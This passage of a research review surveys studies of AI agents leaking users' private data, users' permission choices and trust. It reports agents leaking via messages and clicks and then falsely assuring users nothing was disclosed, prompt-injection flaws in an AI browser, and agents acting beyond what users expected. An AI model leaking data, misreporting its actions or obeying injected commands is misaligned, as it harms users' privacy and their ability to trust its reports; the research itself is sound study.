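
On average, the models leaked in 67.9% of the tasks. Some had low rates partly because they refused tasks, so Goel and Gurevych also calculated the leak rate among attempted tasks. GPT-5.4 leaked in 18.8% of all tasks but refused 41.9%, so it leaked in about 32% (0.188/0.581) of the tasks it attempted.

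| Model | Leaked, all tasks | Refused | Leaked, attempted tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13.7% | 1.7% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.8% | 41.9% | 32.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.2% | 15.4% | 54.5% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 58.1% | 8.5% | 63.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 60.7% | 6.8% | 65.1% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 67.5% | 2.6% | 69.3% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 76.9% | 0.9% | 77.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 65.8% | 16.2% | 78.5% |
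| Kimi K2.6 | 62.4% | 22.2% | 80.2% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 82.9% | 2.6% | 85.1% |
| GLM-5.1 | 85.5% | 4.3% | 89.3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 91.5% | 0.0% | 91.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.2% | 0.9% | 94.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 Max | 97.4% | 0.0% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.3% | 0.0% | 98.3% |

These figures don't estimate how often agents leak in normal use, because the researchers built the test by automatically varying ordinary requests and keeping versions on which three other models had leaked. The results are better for comparing models. Gemini 3.1 Pro included the required information most often and also leaked most often, so a user can't judge how well an agent protects private information by how well it completes tasks.

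In the main test, models received the apps' contents as text. When Goel and Gurevych had the two Claude models operate the apps themselves, Opus leaked in 6 of the 14 runs that got far enough to count, and Sonnet in 8 of 10. There are too few runs to estimate a precise rate, but the results suggest that the problem persists when an agent works on a real screen.

Whether an item counts as a leak is sometimes debatable. In one run, the user asked the agent to check a to-do list and send Nora a message "with the remaining." Opus took the request literally and sent all 12 items, including ones about a vet and a dry cleaner, which was probably not what the user wanted. Other cases are clearer. For example, Sonnet sent a colleague confidential personnel information about three people.

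In a later run of the same tasks, the newer models GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna leaked in 28.1% and 45.0% of attempted tasks, less often than most of the original models. When the researchers told three of the original models to first identify the recipient and what was appropriate to share, and then write, their combined leak rate fell from 51.7% to 16.2% and they completed more tasks.

In a smaller test of OpenClaw, with 39 sequences of tasks, *PrivacyFlow* (2026) found that the most common failure was telling a sensitive fact to someone who shouldn't have it. In one case, the agent mentioned that a houseplant was worth about $5,500. It also put information in places such as calendar descriptions and group messages, where more people could see it than the task required.

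### Leaks through clicks and choices

A user who reads every message can catch the disclosures in those tests, but is less likely to catch what an agent reveals by choosing a link. *AgentTell*, published in September 2026, tested six models for this kind of disclosure: Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna, Qwen3-VL 235B, GLM-4.6V and Kimi K2.6. Its 20 scenarios include the earlier example of a user's affiliation.

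In each scenario, the agent first learned a private fact, such as the user's occupation or subscription plan, on one website. It then did a task on a second website, which offered a general option and several specific ones, each matching a possible version of the fact. The user had told the agent, "Don't tell any website about my other accounts or my personal details." If the agent chose the option that matched the private fact, the choice appeared in the second website's records.

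The agents chose the option that matched the private fact in 61.1% of the 7,630 sessions in which they had visited the first website. The rate ranged from 56.6% for Gemini to 69.9% for GPT-5.6 Luna. The agents might have preferred certain options anyway, so the researchers changed the fact from session to session. The agents chose an option that matched it far more often than one that didn't. The researchers also ran sessions without the first website, and in those the agents chose the general option 87.2% of the time, compared with 31.2% after they had learned the fact.

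In 1,383 sessions, the agent wrote in its notes that it should keep the information private before it reached the second website. It still revealed the information in 56.7% of those sessions. The agents seem to have applied the instruction to what they wrote, but not consistently to what they clicked.

In 34.5% of the sessions with a leak, the agent's final message assured the user that it hadn't disclosed personal or account information. For example, Claude opened a guide for Premium customers and then told the user that it had used the plan name "only" internally, to pick the right guide, but the website had recorded that choice. A user who relied on the agent's report would be worse informed than one who received no report, because they would have a reason to stop looking for leaks.

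The agents most often leaked personal attributes, account settings and links between a user and a particular document. They rarely revealed which bank or health provider the user had. Claude, for instance, declined to import health records because that would have disclosed another account. Agents leaked a fact more often when the first task required them to use it than when they only came across it.

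*AgentTell* used simple, made-up websites designed to offer revealing options, so the 61.1% doesn't estimate the rate on the web. The leaks also aren't always against the user's interests. In one example, the user asks for resources relevant to them, and a clinician may well want the collection for clinicians. A person doing the task themselves might click the same link, but they could decide whether to reveal their occupation. The agent had been told not to reveal it, and it could have completed the task with a general option.

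Similar leaks occur on real shopping sites. In *SPILLage*, Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) ran agents based on GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini 1,080 times on Amazon and eBay, giving them shopping requests mixed with irrelevant personal details. For example, a person with diabetes might ask for glucose test strips and also mention a divorce. An agent could reveal the divorce by typing it into the search box or by clicking on a "Divorce Party" product.

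Disclosures through clicks, scrolling and other navigation were about five times as common as disclosures through typed text. Part of that difference may reflect how often agents click, because the researchers counted individual actions. They also used a language model to judge what a website could infer, and real websites may not infer the same things. When the researchers removed the irrelevant details beforehand, the agents completed up to 17.9% more tasks, so the agents didn't need to disclose those details to shop well.

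### What agents post in public

Most of these tests used invented people. In *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents with real owners on Moltbook, a social network where OpenClaw agents post and people mostly watch. They collected posts from the site's first week, between late January and early February 2026, and matched 10,659 agents to their owners' X accounts.

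According to the researchers' automated checks, 34.6% of these agents had posted sensitive personal information about their owners that wasn't in the agents' public profiles. It ranged from details about work to health and financial problems. The agents posted it without an attacker tricking them. Agents that more closely resembled their owners in topics, values and style were slightly more likely to reveal such information, probably because they had picked up more about their owners.

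This is stronger evidence of leaks in ordinary use than a made-up website can provide, but using Moltbook isn't a typical task for an agent. Its users had connected their agents to a public network, and the sample includes only agents that posted. The researchers also couldn't see the owners' private instructions. Some owners may have been happy for their agents to discuss their jobs, though presumably fewer felt that way about their debts.

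### Which fears have measured support?

Tests of browser assistants support the fear of excessive collection, since one product copied a Social Security number from a tax form. Jarin and colleagues' findings support the fear of lasting storage, since they could still extract some invented details after deleting everything they could. No test is needed to confirm the fear of reuse for training when a provider openly says it does this, as Meta does for Muse.

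Security research also supports the fear of takeover. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) reports that researchers found several prompt injection weaknesses in Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. Some let a malicious web page give the agent commands, and others let attackers extract data from services the user had connected. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a test agent gave information from its owner's mailbox to someone else who asked for it, so an attacker may not need hidden instructions. These cases show that such attacks can work, but not how many users have suffered one.

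Models can infer personal facts from ordinary text, and websites could infer some from an agent's clicks. But none of these studies shows a provider or shop using an agent's data to build a profile of such facts.

None of them tested whether companies illegally sell data that agents collect, either. An outside test could record what leaves a device, but tracing a later sale would be hard. The leak tests also didn't measure harm from hallucinations, because they looked for true facts that the agent had revealed. A false statement that the user is in debt could also do damage, but it would not count as a leak. The pricing error that Meta acknowledged in Muse shows that agents can make costly mistakes during a sale, but not that such mistakes expose private data.

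Users seldom mention several of the risks that researchers have measured most directly: true but inappropriate details in a message, choices that reveal a private fact, and false assurances afterwards. The figure of 25 people in 300 gives a rough idea of how rarely people raise disclosure in messages unprompted, but there is no comparable figure for the other two risks. *From Awareness to Practice*, a survey of 267 US chatbot users by Gumusel, Yan and Otenen (2026), found moderate concern about privacy and a reluctance to share credit card or Social Security numbers. Withholding those numbers does not stop an agent from revealing a user's occupation by opening a link.

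*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) noted in July that researchers had not yet systematically examined agents from the user's point of view. People may know about a risk and still not mention it, so to find out whether they overlook the information an agent's clicks can leak, researchers could show them a shopping errand an agent has completed and ask what the shop learned about the customer.

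## Which kinds of data, and which uses of them, do users most want to protect?

People who worry about agents may still want to use them, so they have to decide what data to share. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Yuhao Wu and colleagues asked 203 US adults to make many such decisions, partly to test whether software could predict their choices. According to *PrivacySIM* (2026), which reuses the participants' answers, they imagined training a personal assistant named MIRA in 2049. MIRA asked to use particular data with particular apps to carry out requests such as planning a trip or retrieving tax records.

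### Four ways to answer a request

Participants could share the data with MIRA or refuse, and they could make either answer permanent ("always share" or "never share") or have MIRA ask again next time. The permanent answers are standing instructions, like the "always allow" that Matt Robb gave Muse. OpenAI offered all of these options except "never share" in its custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that people set up for particular purposes.

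| Area | "Always share" | "Never share" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entertainment | 55.6% | 2.9% |
| Health and fitness | 48.9% | 7.7% |
| Smart home | 41.6% | 9.3% |
| Travel | 36.0% | 10.5% |
| Shopping | 32.2% | 12.0% |
| Work and productivity | 30.8% | 8.6% |
| Social | 30.4% | 8.1% |
| Finance | 22.2% | 16.9% |

These are percentages of decisions, not of people. "Never share" made up about a tenth of all decisions, but 68% of participants chose it at least once.

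Participants were most guarded about financial data, but they still usually shared it, mostly on the condition that MIRA ask again next time. For the banking app, they chose "yes, but ask me next time" in 50.6% of decisions and "always" in 24.8%.

Health's place near the top of the table is more surprising. The apps in this area included a fitness tracker and a hospital booking service, both of which can do little without health data. People also largely agreed about some of this data. The standard deviation was 0.244 for diagnostic test results and 0.498 for account credentials. If the researchers scored each answer as 1 for sharing and 0 for refusing, the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the proportion who shared. Under that scoring, about 94% of answers about test results were the same, presumably in favor of sharing, while answers about credentials were split almost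 evenly.

Participants refused to share a child's name most often (65.1% of requests), ahead of work information (57.4%) and passport information (54.0%). They withheld Social Security numbers in about 46% of cases where the task needed them. A child's name is information about someone other than the participant. Wu and colleagues also note that a made-up name would sometimes work just as well, so participants may lose little by withholding the real one.

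### The same data for a different task

*PrivacySIM* reports that participants allowed the same type of data, such as location, to be used for one app or purpose and refused it for another. For example, someone might let a weather service use their location but not let an online shop do so.

The differences between apps are harder to interpret. Participants chose "always share" for the cloud drive in 27.9% of decisions about social tasks and 17.8% of those about travel. But in the travel tasks, MIRA always used the drive to fetch documents such as passport scans and visa records, so people may have been protecting those documents rather than objecting to the drive being used for travel.

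Participants were also much more likely to share data they thought the task needed. Before deciding on permissions, they picked out the data they thought MIRA would need. Of the data it did not need, they shared about 78% of what they had believed was necessary and about 38% of what they had recognized as unnecessary. People who are generally willing to share may also be quicker to see data as necessary, so the mistaken belief may not explain the whole gap. Still, the gap suggests that many people would give an agent data they want to protect if they thought the task required it.

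In entertainment and smart home tasks, about 85% of participants either allowed everything or refused everything, compared with only 32% to 44% in finance, travel and shopping. Finance requests, for instance, covered both savings goals and bank account numbers, so a single answer suited fewer people.

No one in this study gave away real data. The researchers also asked about privacy concerns at the start, to make participants think about privacy before they answered. People who are busy booking a flight may be less careful.

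### Why did the recipient make no difference for chat logs?

Contextual integrity, the theory that information should flow according to the norms of its setting, would predict that people allow their location data to be used for one purpose but not another. A survey that tested the theory on chatbot conversations seems to contradict it. Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 US ChatGPT users for *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, presented at the 2025 AIES conference on AI, ethics and society. Each user read 30 short scenarios in which someone had shared their ChatGPT conversations with an organization or researcher, then rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed that the sharing was appropriate and that it would concern them.

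All the scenarios followed one template, with seven details chosen at random. For example, a hospital in the European Union might receive a person's conversations about legal advice and use them to personalize advertising. The scenario would also state whether the person knew about this, whether the conversations were anonymous, and whether they still contained identifying details.

| Detail | Number of versions | Largest change in appropriateness | Largest change in concern |
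| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recipient | 7 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Recipient's location | 3 | Not significant | 0.8 |
| Purpose | 8 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Type of conversation | 5 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Consent or notice | 3 | 4.2* | 2.4* |
| Anonymity | 2 | 1.4* | 1.1 |
| Removal of identifying details | 2 | 2.0* | 2.3* |

The changes are in points out of 100, compared with a baseline version of each detail, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant one. (The paper reports no significant effect of location on appropriateness, but the estimates it prints there repeat those for two of the recipients.)

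Tran and colleagues emphasize informed consent, but their results show only that people objected to not being told. Scenarios in which someone asked for consent in advance scored 0.4 points higher on appropriateness than those in which the person was merely informed, a difference well within the margin of error.

The baseline scenario, which included every safeguard, scored only about 41 out of 100. Without notice, anonymity or the removal of identifying details, the score would be about 7.5 points lower. The safeguards made the sharing slightly less objectionable, but most people apparently disliked it with or without them.

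In the theory of contextual integrity, consent and anonymity count as conditions on the flow of information, but the recipient and the type of information also matter. In this survey, however, it made no detectable difference whether a hospital or an insurance company received the conversations.

The most convincing explanation is that the analysis averaged over the combinations of details that matter in the theory. People may accept that a hospital uses health conversations to assess mental health, but object if it uses them for advertising. These reactions could cancel out when averaged over all purposes and types of conversation, making hospitals look no different from insurers. Tran and colleagues estimated the effect of each detail separately and acknowledge that their method couldn't isolate more complex information flows without a higher risk of false positives.

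Statistical power explains part of the contrast. The 9,000 judgments gave about 4,500 for each version of a two-version detail, but only about 1,290 for each of the seven recipients. Because standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of judgments, the errors for recipients should be about √(4,500/1,290) ≈ 1.9 times as large, which matches the actual errors of roughly 1.1 and 0.6 points. A two-point effect would therefore be statistically significant for the removal of identifying details but not for a recipient. The survey does rule out a large average difference in appropriateness between an insurer and a hospital, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.9 to 2.5 points.

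The wording may also have affected the results. The recipient, location and purpose were all in the first sentence, while each safeguard had its own sentence at the end. After a dozen nearly identical paragraphs, some people probably skimmed. Half of the respondents finished the whole survey, which had four other parts, in 17.5 minutes or less. Skimming would weaken every effect, which could be why even secret sharing changed the ratings by only about four points.

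The scenarios also differed from an agent's work because they involved organizations using chat logs mostly for their own ends, whereas MIRA would use data to do something the user had asked for. People may object to almost any handover of their conversations, yet distinguish between cases when they get something in return. The survey of home assistants in China fits this idea because sending data out of the home raised perceived risk less for calling a taxi than for viewing a map. Researchers could test the idea by varying the recipient within a task that an agent does for the user and analyzing combinations of recipient and purpose.

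### What may an agent tell other people?

Agents also pass information to friends, colleagues and strangers. In *It's My Agent, Not Me*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 169 US adults in August 2025 which messages they would be comfortable with, using 60 scenarios that violated common privacy norms. In one scenario, a person tells a mutual friend about the new daily routine of someone who survived partner violence.

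Each participant judged about ten scenarios in a single role, as the sender, the recipient or the person the information was about. Some read that a person was sending the message, and the others that the sender's AI assistant was sending it automatically. For each scenario, they said yes or no to nine versions of the message, which combined three levels of detail with three levels of identification. The mildest version about the survivor was "A friend of mine is settling into a healthier daily routine." The most revealing named Emily and mentioned her first therapy session and her morning runs in the park.

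In 72% of cases, participants accepted some versions and rejected others. Most people therefore didn't treat even a sensitive topic as entirely off limits.

Having an agent send the message didn't significantly lower acceptance overall. But when an agent shared the senders' own information, they were about 24 percentage points less likely to accept it if the message named them, except in very detailed messages, where the drop wasn't significant. When senders shared their own information in person, naming themselves made little difference.

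Recipients reacted even more strongly. When an agent sent the message, their acceptance fell by 28 to 30 points if it identified the sender and by 13 to 15 points if it identified someone else. But their acceptance rose by 14 to 16 points for detailed messages about other people whom the agent didn't identify.

People whose information someone else's agent was sharing showed no significant change in acceptance. Across all roles, participants accepted only about one in five messages that identified a third party, which left little room for a further drop, so the lack of change doesn't mean these people were indifferent.

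The finding that using an agent had no overall effect is less certain than the finding that including names did. Each participant judged messages with and without names, but saw only messages from people or only messages from agents, so the study could detect an effect of names more easily. When the information was the sender's own, the estimated odds of acceptance were about 40% lower with an agent, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

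The researchers highlighted names and details in the messages and told participants to base their judgments on them, which may have made names seem more important. Real agents don't highlight what they are about to reveal. In the experiment by Zhang, Guo and Li, many people accepted an agent's message and only later saw harm in what it disclosed, so people may have clear limits and still not notice when an agent crosses them.

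A single default wouldn't suit everyone either. On average, two people judging the same scenario in the same role gave the same answer for 59% of its versions, compared with the 50% expected if they had answered by coin toss.

### What practitioners refuse outright

The software practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues were stricter. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 61.7% would never grant an agent access to sensitive data, and 58.9% would never grant access to email or other personal information. Interviewees also ruled out passwords, access tokens and confidential company data.

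By comparison, 56.1% would never grant root access, which gives an agent full control of the computer, and only 23.4% would never let an agent delete files. This order may reflect what people think they can undo. One interviewee relied on backups and on Git, a system that keeps earlier versions of files, to recover from an agent's mistakes, but a backup can't take back a password that an agent has sent to a provider. Programming work also sometimes involves deleting files, but it rarely involves reading the programmer's email.

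Almost all respondents (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access, which prevents an agent from changing files. A read-only agent can still collect every customer record in a folder, so protecting sensitive data also requires limiting which folders it can open. Most respondents seemed to see the value of such limits, since 81.3% were more willing to grant access with clear bounds.

These refusals look much stricter than those in the MIRA study, where "never share" made up about 11% of decisions. Part of the gap arises because the practitioner survey counted people, while MIRA counted decisions. The practitioners were also stating a general rule, while MIRA's users were considering a single item for a specific task and would have lost something by refusing. A coding agent, by contrast, can usually do its job without anyone's email. The survey also offered "sensitive data" as a ready-made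 option, and people may call data sensitive partly because they don't want to share it. It is perhaps more surprising, then, that 38.3% didn't rule out sharing it.

### Does health data rank below email?

Zhang and colleagues drew on their 15 interviews to rank 13 kinds of information by importance when they designed PrivWeb, their add-on for browser agents.

| Sensitivity | Kinds of information |
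| --- | --- |
| High | Financial information, ID, online identity, email |
| Medium | Name, address, phone number, demographic details, health information |
| Low | Location, affiliation, time, educational records |

PrivWeb hides all of this from the agent by default, but it pauses the agent and requires the user to decide only for the top group, which includes email addresses. For a diagnosis, it shows a notice that doesn't interrupt the task.

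The ranking is a design choice based on what interviewees talked about, not a measurement of how they rated each kind of data. "Email" seems to mean an email address, because it comes from a list of personal identifiers. Its high position fits the interviewees' fear of losing control of their accounts, since people often log in with an email address. Interviewees mainly used agents for work such as reviewing code, writing reports and searching for literature, where health information probably rarely appeared on the screen.

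The order was very different in Tran and colleagues' survey, where 98% of respondents rated their Social Security number as highly sensitive, compared with 68% for their health, 65% for their location over time, 22% for chatbot conversations and 7% for the contents of their emails. Location, which PrivWeb puts in its lowest group, came close to health, perhaps because the survey asked about a record of movements rather than a single place.

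Yet email was also what the same people were least willing to let a chatbot access. Their answers about email depend so much on the question asked that no single ranking can capture them.

| Question | Who answered | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Are the contents of your emails highly sensitive? | 300 US ChatGPT users | 7% said yes |
| Would you give chatbots access to your email for more personalized responses? | The same 300 people | Average agreement of 16.6 out of 100 |
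| Would you grant an agent access to email or other personal information? | 107 software practitioners | 58.9% said never |
| May MIRA use this item with your email app for this request? | 203 US adults | Yes in 85% of decisions about travel and 81% of those about work |

A whole mailbox contains letters from clinics, bank notices and password-reset links, even though a typical email may seem dull. People who think of single messages could reasonably call email harmless and still refuse to give a chatbot access to the account. MIRA asked for one item at a time and for a stated reason, which probably explains much of the difference.

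Financial information and ID numbers, which are at the top of PrivWeb's ranking, seem likely to rank high among other users too. US participants guarded both closely, although the studies asked different questions. Where health information ranks is much less certain. In the MIRA study, people guarded it less than financial data, but they were sharing it for tasks that needed it, such as booking a hospital appointment. An agent shopping for shoes would have no such reason to use a diagnosis it came across.

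Users also don't treat all health information alike. Participants chose "always share" in 54.0% of decisions about the hospital booking app but 41.0% of those about a pregnancy app, where "never share" was almost twice as common as for the hospital app. Only one of the 15 PrivWeb interviewees was a woman, so concerns about pregnancy may not have come up, although Wu and colleagues found no substantial difference between men's and women's permissions overall.

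## What makes users trust or distrust an agent with their data?

Users' willingness to share a bank balance or a diagnosis also depends on how much they trust the agent and the company behind it. They can't observe what a provider does with their data, so they judge the provider by things they can see, many of which have little to do with data.

### How researchers measure trust and distrust

Researchers commonly define trust in a machine as the attitude that it will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person could be harmed. Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, separate this attitude from reliance, which is a behavior, and from trustworthiness, which is a property of the machine. People often trust machines that are not trustworthy.

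The usual questionnaire for measuring trust is the Trust between People and Automation scale, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. Respondents rate 12 statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). In a version adapted for agents, five statements express distrust, such as "This AI agent is deceptive," and seven express trust, such as "This AI agent is dependable." None of them mentions data, though "This AI agent provides security" comes closest. A high score therefore shows that someone trusts the agent, but not that they trust it with their data.

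Jian and colleagues found that answers to statements about trust and statements about distrust were almost perfect opposites, with correlations of −0.95 to −0.96, so they treated trust and distrust as two ends of one scale. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues tested this in *To Trust or Distrust AI* (2024) with 1,485 US adults. Each person watched one video of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car. One of the two systems worked well and the other failed. The failing chatbot said, for example, that 50 is bigger than 5,000.

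This time the correlation was only −0.70. Random error in the answers weakens a correlation, but correcting for it with the reliabilities the researchers report gives −0.70/√(0.94 × 0.88) ≈ −0.77, still well short of −1. A statistical model with separate factors for trust and distrust also fitted the answers better than a model with one factor, although it missed one of the researchers' own standards for a good fit. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge that the results could also arise because people respond differently to negatively worded statements whatever the topic, and the statistics alone can't show which explanation is right.

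In theory, low trust and high distrust involve different expectations. Visser and colleagues, drawing on a 1998 paper by Lewicki, McAllister and Bies, explain that someone with low trust doesn't expect the other party to do them good, while someone with high distrust expects it to do them harm. A person can hold either attitude without the other, or both at once. The table gives examples for an agent that can read its user's email.

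| | Low distrust | High distrust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low trust | A new user has no opinion of the agent yet | A user has heard that the agent leaks messages and avoids it |
| High trust | A user likes its work and never checks what it reads | A user lets it sort newsletters but keeps it away from letters from a clinic |

Many researchers reverse the distrust answers and average all 12 answers, which hides these differences. A new user who averages 2 on both sets of statements scores (7 × 2 + 5 × 6)/12 ≈ 3.7 overall. An experienced user who averages 5 for trust and 6 for distrust scores (7 × 5 + 5 × 2)/12 ≈ 3.8. Their scores are nearly the same, but the new user lacks information, while the experienced user has specific reasons to be careful. Scharowski and colleagues therefore advise researchers to report separate scores for trust and distrust.

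### Where distrust came from in the PrivWeb interviews

The 15 experienced users whom Zhang and colleagues interviewed in China generally distrusted GUI agents. Public incidents and other people's stories of bad experiences had made some of them more suspicious. One participant had seen similar software fail to protect privacy, and Zhang and colleagues report that people with such experience tended to consider GUI agents particularly risky. Another thought people probably care most about "the company's reputation built over time."

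Other reasons came from using the agents. One participant had noticed that an agent didn't behave as claimed, and another suspected the company of deceiving them. Several said trust takes time to develop.

Some of these reasons are better evidence than others about a particular agent's data practices. A company's record is some evidence of how it will treat the next customer's data. A story about a different company's product is much weaker evidence, though it can alert a user to a danger they hadn't considered. A mismatch between claims and behavior is the most direct evidence, but only if the user has understood the claim. Matt Robb, for example, thought Muse had broken a promise to check with him, then learned that he had chosen "always allow". Zhang and colleagues don't describe the incidents or mismatches their participants had in mind, and they attribute most of these reasons to only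 one or two people.

The interviews also suggest how a worry about one data practice can turn into distrust of a whole product. The participant who had seen similar software fail believed that agents took screenshots and wondered whether the company would reuse the images. This person felt a lack of control because the agents' workings were so opaque. The participant who suspected deception found it "exhausting to repeatedly specify my needs", only for the system to ignore them and reuse the data without consent. Both users started with a worry about a single practice, had no way to check it, and relied on evidence from elsewhere instead.

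Users have some reason to extend the distrust to the whole product. If they can't find out what happens to a screenshot, they usually can't find out what happens to a password or a saved memory either, and the same company handles all three. But Zhang and colleagues grouped the comments by theme and didn't record which opinion people formed first. Someone could have started to worry about screenshots because they already distrusted the company.

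### Does trust depend on when the agent asks?

Interviews can't separate the agent's access to data from its freedom to act, but an experiment can vary both. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, did this with 450 US adults. (This is not the PrivWeb team. Two of its members ran the earlier experiment in which people compared their own messages with an agent's.)

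Participants first supplied real information about themselves, including three things they wouldn't want the other people in the scenario to know. The scenario was either a weekly meeting with two colleagues or a discussion with an aunt and a cousin about a trip. The researchers turned this information into notes and calendar entries. An agent running on GPT-4o-mini then spoke for the participant in a group chat, sending five messages to two characters who mostly followed a script.

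The researchers randomly assigned 50 people to each of nine versions, which combined three levels of data access with three levels of autonomy. The agent could use all the participant's information, everything except the private details, or none of it. It asked for approval before every message, only when a separate model had detected sensitive information (which the researchers call "risk-contingent autonomy"), or never.

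Afterward, participants rated their privacy concern with one question and their trust with the 12 statements of the trust scale. The table compares each version with an agent that had all the data and asked every time. Each figure is a sum of coefficients from the researchers' regressions, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Outcome | When the agent asked | All the data | Private details removed | No data |
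| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Privacy concern | Before every message | 0 | −1.39 | −2.07 |
| Privacy concern | When it detected a risk | −0.79 | −1.45 | −1.04 |
| Privacy concern | Never | −0.23 | −1.75 | −1.44 |
| Trust | Before every message | 0 | +0.88 | +0.97 |
| Trust | When it detected a risk | +0.49 | +0.65 | +0.87 |
| Trust | Never | −0.09 | +0.86 | +0.65 |

People worried more and trusted an agent less when it had access to private details. When the agent asked about every message, removing those details increased trust by almost a full point. When the agent had all the data, people trusted it more and worried less if it asked only about risky messages than if it asked about all of them. The experiment detected no difference in trust or worry between an agent that never asked and one that always did.

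Zhang and colleagues conclude that selective asking weakens the harmful effects of personalization. The gap in privacy concern between an agent with all the data and one with none shrank from 2.07 points to 0.24, but less than half of this change came from people worrying less about the agent with all the data. The rest came from people whose agent had no data, whose concern was about a point higher when it asked selectively than when it asked every time. The trust result is more encouraging because most of the narrowing came from higher trust in the agent with all the data.

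The proposed explanation is perceived control. The researchers measured it by asking participants, for example, how strongly they agreed that they could control what the agent revealed about them. When the agent had all the data, selective asking increased perceived control by 0.48 points on a five-point scale. Each additional point of perceived control was associated with 0.42 points more trust and 0.48 points less concern. The estimated effect of selective asking through perceived control is therefore about 0.20 points more trust (0.48 × 0.42) and about 0.23 points less concern (0.48 × 0.48).

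These effects are small compared with the overall differences of 0.49 and 0.79, so perceived control probably explains only part of those differences. The researchers also measured control and trust in the same survey, so people may have felt in control because they already trusted the agent. And selective asking didn't always make people feel more in control. The feeling was most common, at 86%, among people who approved every message from an agent that couldn't reveal their private details.

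Surprisingly, people felt more in control of an agent that gave them fewer decisions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that constant approval is tiring, but five messages seem too few to tire anyone. A pause just before a leak may also have shown people that the system could recognize a private detail.

People trusted the agent more when it asked selectively, but there is no sign that they stopped more leaks. Every participant whose agent had all the data encountered at least one of their own private details in its messages, yet 37% said the messages contained nothing sensitive. Of the 50 people with selective asking, 34 noticed something sensitive, compared with 31 of the 50 who approved every message. The researchers count this as an improvement, but the difference is only three people. Among those who noticed, 28 removed at least one private detail with selective asking, and 30 did so when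 they approved every message.

The safeguard also worked fairly well in this experiment. The detector missed private details in 61 of the 2,250 messages, about one in six of the messages that contained any, and participants who experienced a miss trusted the agent about 0.58 points less. The researchers replaced 11 participants whose agent had missed a private detail and never given a correct warning. The results therefore show how people respond to a safeguard they have mostly seen work.

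The experiment appears to treat trust as a single score, which Scharowski and colleagues advise against. A drop in that score could mean that people lost confidence in the agent or began to think it deceptive. The single question about privacy concern also doesn't distinguish worry about the aunt from worry about the provider. Participants were probably thinking mostly of their supposed relatives, since they were watching the agent talk to them.

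### Twenty students and an email

In a July 2026 study, *Assistant or Actor?*, 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech used the agent OpenClaw for five tasks. All had used ChatGPT, but none had used an agent like this one. After each task, they answered one question each about success, trust and whether they wanted the agent to ask before acting, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted it to ask first |
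| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Draft and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for a grade | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

OpenClaw wrote and sent an email without showing a draft, and all 20 students mentioned this when asked what had been confusing or risky. The researchers coined the term "delegation regret" for dissatisfaction with an agent that does a task competently but goes beyond what the user would have authorized. One student thought it risky to send an email without a check, "but it did a good job with the information provided."

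A simpler explanation is that the students may have been unhappy with the email itself. It had the lowest ratings for both success and trust, and opinions of its success varied widely. The researchers report that most students found the content adequate or good, but not whether those who rated it highest also trusted the agent less, a comparison that would separate the two explanations. Everyone also did the tasks in the same order, so the email was the first time they had seen the agent act on the outside world.

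The task was to draft *and send* an email, so OpenClaw did not strictly exceed its authority. One student admitted having asked for this but still thought "there should exist a guardrail to prevent it from taking final actions" before a person had reviewed them. The students apparently saw their instruction as permission to prepare the email and expected to give separate permission to send it.

The schedule task is a clearer case of an agent doing something nobody requested. OpenClaw saved a file to the computer, and eight students were surprised to find it there. One complained that the agent had "failed to mention" it. Yet trust in this task was about as high as in the others. An extra file is easy to delete, but an email can't be taken back once a professor has read it. The students' reactions seem to have depended less on whether the agent exceeded its instructions than on whether someone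 else would see the result and whether they could undo it.

The tuition deadline task may be the most telling one for privacy. Several students were concerned that the agent had read financial documents unrelated to the question, but the task still had the second-highest trust rating of the five. Before the session, 14 of the 20 students had said they worried about the privacy of their files or accounts. They had little reason to mind either the unnecessary reading or the unwanted email, because the documents were made up and the email went to a test account. Even so, the email lowered their trust, while the reading apparently didn't.

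The researchers conclude that people trust an agent task by task, whereas the PrivWeb interviewees spoke of distrusting whole products. Part of this difference comes from the questions, since the students rated the agent after every task and the interviewees discussed data practices in general. The same person can also reasonably hold both attitudes, because the risk of an embarrassing email varies with the task while the provider's rules for storing data often stay the same. At the end, 14 students considered OpenClaw more capable than a normal chatbot and 18 considered it riskier, so at least 12 considered it both.

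### Does good work show that an agent is safe with data?

In Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's 1995 model, which much later research uses, people consider someone trustworthy because of their ability, benevolence and integrity. A user can judge an agent's ability from its work, but how it treats data depends more on integrity, mainly its provider's, which the user sees little of. The user may therefore mistakenly trust an agent with data because it does good work. Scharowski and colleagues describe a similar mistake, in which someone who sees a chatbot write excellent poems may go on to trust it for scientific references.

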